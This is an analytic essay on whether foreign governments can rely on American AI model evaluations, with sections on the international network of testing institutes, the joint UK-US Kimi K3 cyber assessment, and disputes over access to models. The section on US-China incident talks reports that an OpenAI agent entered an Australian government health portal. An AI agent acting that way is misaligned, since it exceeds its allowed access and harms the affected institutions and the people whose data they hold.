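A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, including China's, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It did not blame delegation itself. Foreign regulators had known for years that Boeing employees did much of the certifying, but they relied on the FAA anyway and changed their behaviour only after people died. If AI is similar, close ties between testers and developers may do little to reduce foreign trust in a government until a model it called safe does serious damage.

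The comparison with aviation overstates how well other governments could check American AI models themselves. Europe could check Boeing's work because it had engineers who were used to certifying Airbus aircraft, and because Boeing couldn't sell the MAX to European airlines without European approval. Few governments have comparable AI testers, and the US government can stop an American developer from showing them a model.

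### The international network

Governments have started to build the shared methods that such reliance would need. In November 2024, testing bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its mission statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. The United States hosted the launch and was the network's first chair.

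A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" suited the Trump administration, but Britain had already dropped the word from its own institute's name. The United States remains a member. No public evidence shows that the handover to Britain reflected a loss of confidence in the Americans, and Washington may simply have wanted a smaller role.

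The network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators at its 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. That would help Norway judge competence. Canada's institute added a paper arguing that evaluators should disclose their purpose and methods but withhold weapons-related data and the details of successful attacks on safeguards.

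All this is about how to test well. It doesn't help Norway find out whether a tester hopes to work for Larch or whether a minister has blocked a report. Still, the guidance builds on a document by NIST, CAISI's parent institute, so other governments' testers evidently still consider American technical work worth using.

### Joint tests

Governments that test a model together have to rely on each other. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. In May 2026 the British institute made a narrower agreement with its Australian counterpart, covering best practice and research findings.

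The Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026, a product of the British-American partnership, gave other governments a good deal to check. UK AISI and CAISI named the public set of hacking tasks they used, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, and explained that they had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' maximum capabilities. They reported that Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with seven of ten for the best model tested earlier. They also warned that the simulation had no active defenders, and that Kimi K3's overall score was less certain than the other models' scores because it came from the Carnegie Mellon tasks alone.

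Norway could rely on this report more safely than on most. A joint report is also harder to suppress, because both governments have the results. However, the report credits every result to both bodies, so an outsider can't tell whether each body repeated the other's tests or the two divided the work. If they divided it, one body's mistake would end up in the joint finding.

Both governments were also willing to publish unfavorable findings about a Chinese model. A joint report that named an American model and found its safeguards weaker than the developer claimed would be a much harder test of the partnership.

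*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, describes how the US can let its partners down. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. An ally waiting for those results would have gone without them, even though CAISI was able to test the model quickly. The article calls for standing joint assessments with close partners, partly because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss them as American protectionism.

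### How allies reacted to losing access

The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 applied to allies and rivals alike. Leaders objected publicly within days. At a G7 meeting, French President Emmanuel Macron called the restrictions a "bad thing" and the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to an Al Jazeera report in Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, responded that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). Her spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*).

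TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Downing Street spent a weekend privately asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The account relies on an anonymous source.

Britain's access problems continued after the controls ended that month. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organisations only. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report, cites a government source as saying that British national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion, though nobody confirmed it. An earlier step described in the same article is better evidence of British concern than any complaint. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered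 an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

Later in September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly reports that a senior American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. The two accounts are consistent if American officials had finished reviewing Astra before the British tested it.

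The reason given to Politico was that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models. That is a reasonable use of a few weeks' head start, and it doesn't imply any doubt about British testers' skill. But it leaves Britain's systems exposed while the United States fixes its own.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan lobbied for the reversal that restored Britain's access in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He announced that UK AISI was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

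Commentators have gone further than the officials. The five senators who asked the administration for a public standard warned in the same letter, from the Office of Senator Schiff, that allies may doubt whether American systems will be available when needed and may turn to Chinese ones, but they cited no ally who had said so. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that Washington's ability to withdraw models threatens Britain's capacity to protect its networks. These forecasts are plausible, but they are not evidence that any government has switched suppliers.

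European researchers disagree about how Europe should ensure its access to capable AI models. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

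### Do industry ties make foreign officials trust the tests less?

The British and European complaints are about supply, which is part of continuity. None of these officials said that American tests were wrong or that companies had influenced the tests. No foreign official appears to have said publicly that they trust CAISI's findings less because of its ties to industry or the loss of its staff. The same is true of UK AISI, even though a former prime minister now advises one of the companies it tests. American officials have criticised Brussels for being too hard on AI companies, which is close to the opposite of accusing it of being influenced by them.

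Britain, CAISI's closest partner, published the Kimi K3 report with CAISI despite the summer's restrictions on CAISI's reports and the departure of its director. This suggests that the testers still trusted each other, since British officials could have released their own results alone if they had thought the American half unsound.

A lack of public criticism is weak evidence of trust, because a diplomat who needs Washington's permission to test the next model has good reason not to call American testers captured by industry. Officials may also act on their doubts in small, private ways, such as rerunning a partner's test before briefing a minister. Minutes of the institutes' meetings, or a count of how often they repeat each other's work, would be better evidence than speeches, but neither is public.

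### China and the talks on AI incidents

Chinese criticism of American oversight mostly concerns motive. Chinese ministries have for years accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese technology. CAISI makes that accusation easier to believe. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report showed American AI dominating. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether he would have released a report showing the reverse.

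At the Paris summit in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued that open models give people a better chance of finding problems and that the big companies' lack of transparency makes people nervous. China's leading developers release many open models, so the argument also serves Chinese interests. Her criticism concerns what companies disclose, not whether they have captured American regulators.

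The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Because only the American side has described it, China has little basis for holding the United States to it.

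An incident channel needs less trust than a shared test, because each side only has to believe that the other will report incidents. But officials can report only what they know. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal in June and that Australian officials disclosed it in September. Information Age reported that the Australian government didn't know until that month. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Chinese officials might detect the attack before the developer told the US government. They would then have to decide whether US officials were ignorant or lying, and weak US reporting requirements for developers would make it harder to prove that those officials hadn't known.

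### Cooperation without trust

Trust arguably matters less than all this implies. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other in 1987, when they agreed to destroy a class of missiles and sent inspectors to watch. On this view, governments cooperate on AI because none of them wants criminals to have a model that can attack hospitals, and sensible governments check what others tell them. Röttger's proposal follows the same logic, since a contract backed by trade threats doesn't depend on goodwill.

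This explains the British-American relationship quite well. Britain quarrelled with Washington over access in June and September, but worked with CAISI in July, when both wanted to know what Kimi K3 could do. It also explains why CAISI's troubles have had so little visible effect on UK AISI, which runs its own tests and never had to rely on CAISI's results.

Checking depends on access, however, which is uneven. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open Chinese model and repeat the Kimi K3 tests. A foreign government can test the public version of a closed American model after release, but to see an earlier version or one without safeguards, it needs the company's cooperation and, in practice, the US government's. Inspectors could count missiles because both sides had agreed to let them in, but no agreement gives Britain or the EU a right to inspect American models that the US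 government wants to keep in the country.

Verifying another government's finding also requires testers, and most countries have no institute. The Norwegian ministry can't verify CAISI's finding, but it can ask whether UK AISI tested the same version separately and got the same result. If only CAISI has tested the model, Norway would do better to treat the finding as one country's opinion and keep Larch's model away from the systems that run its hospitals until someone else has tested it.
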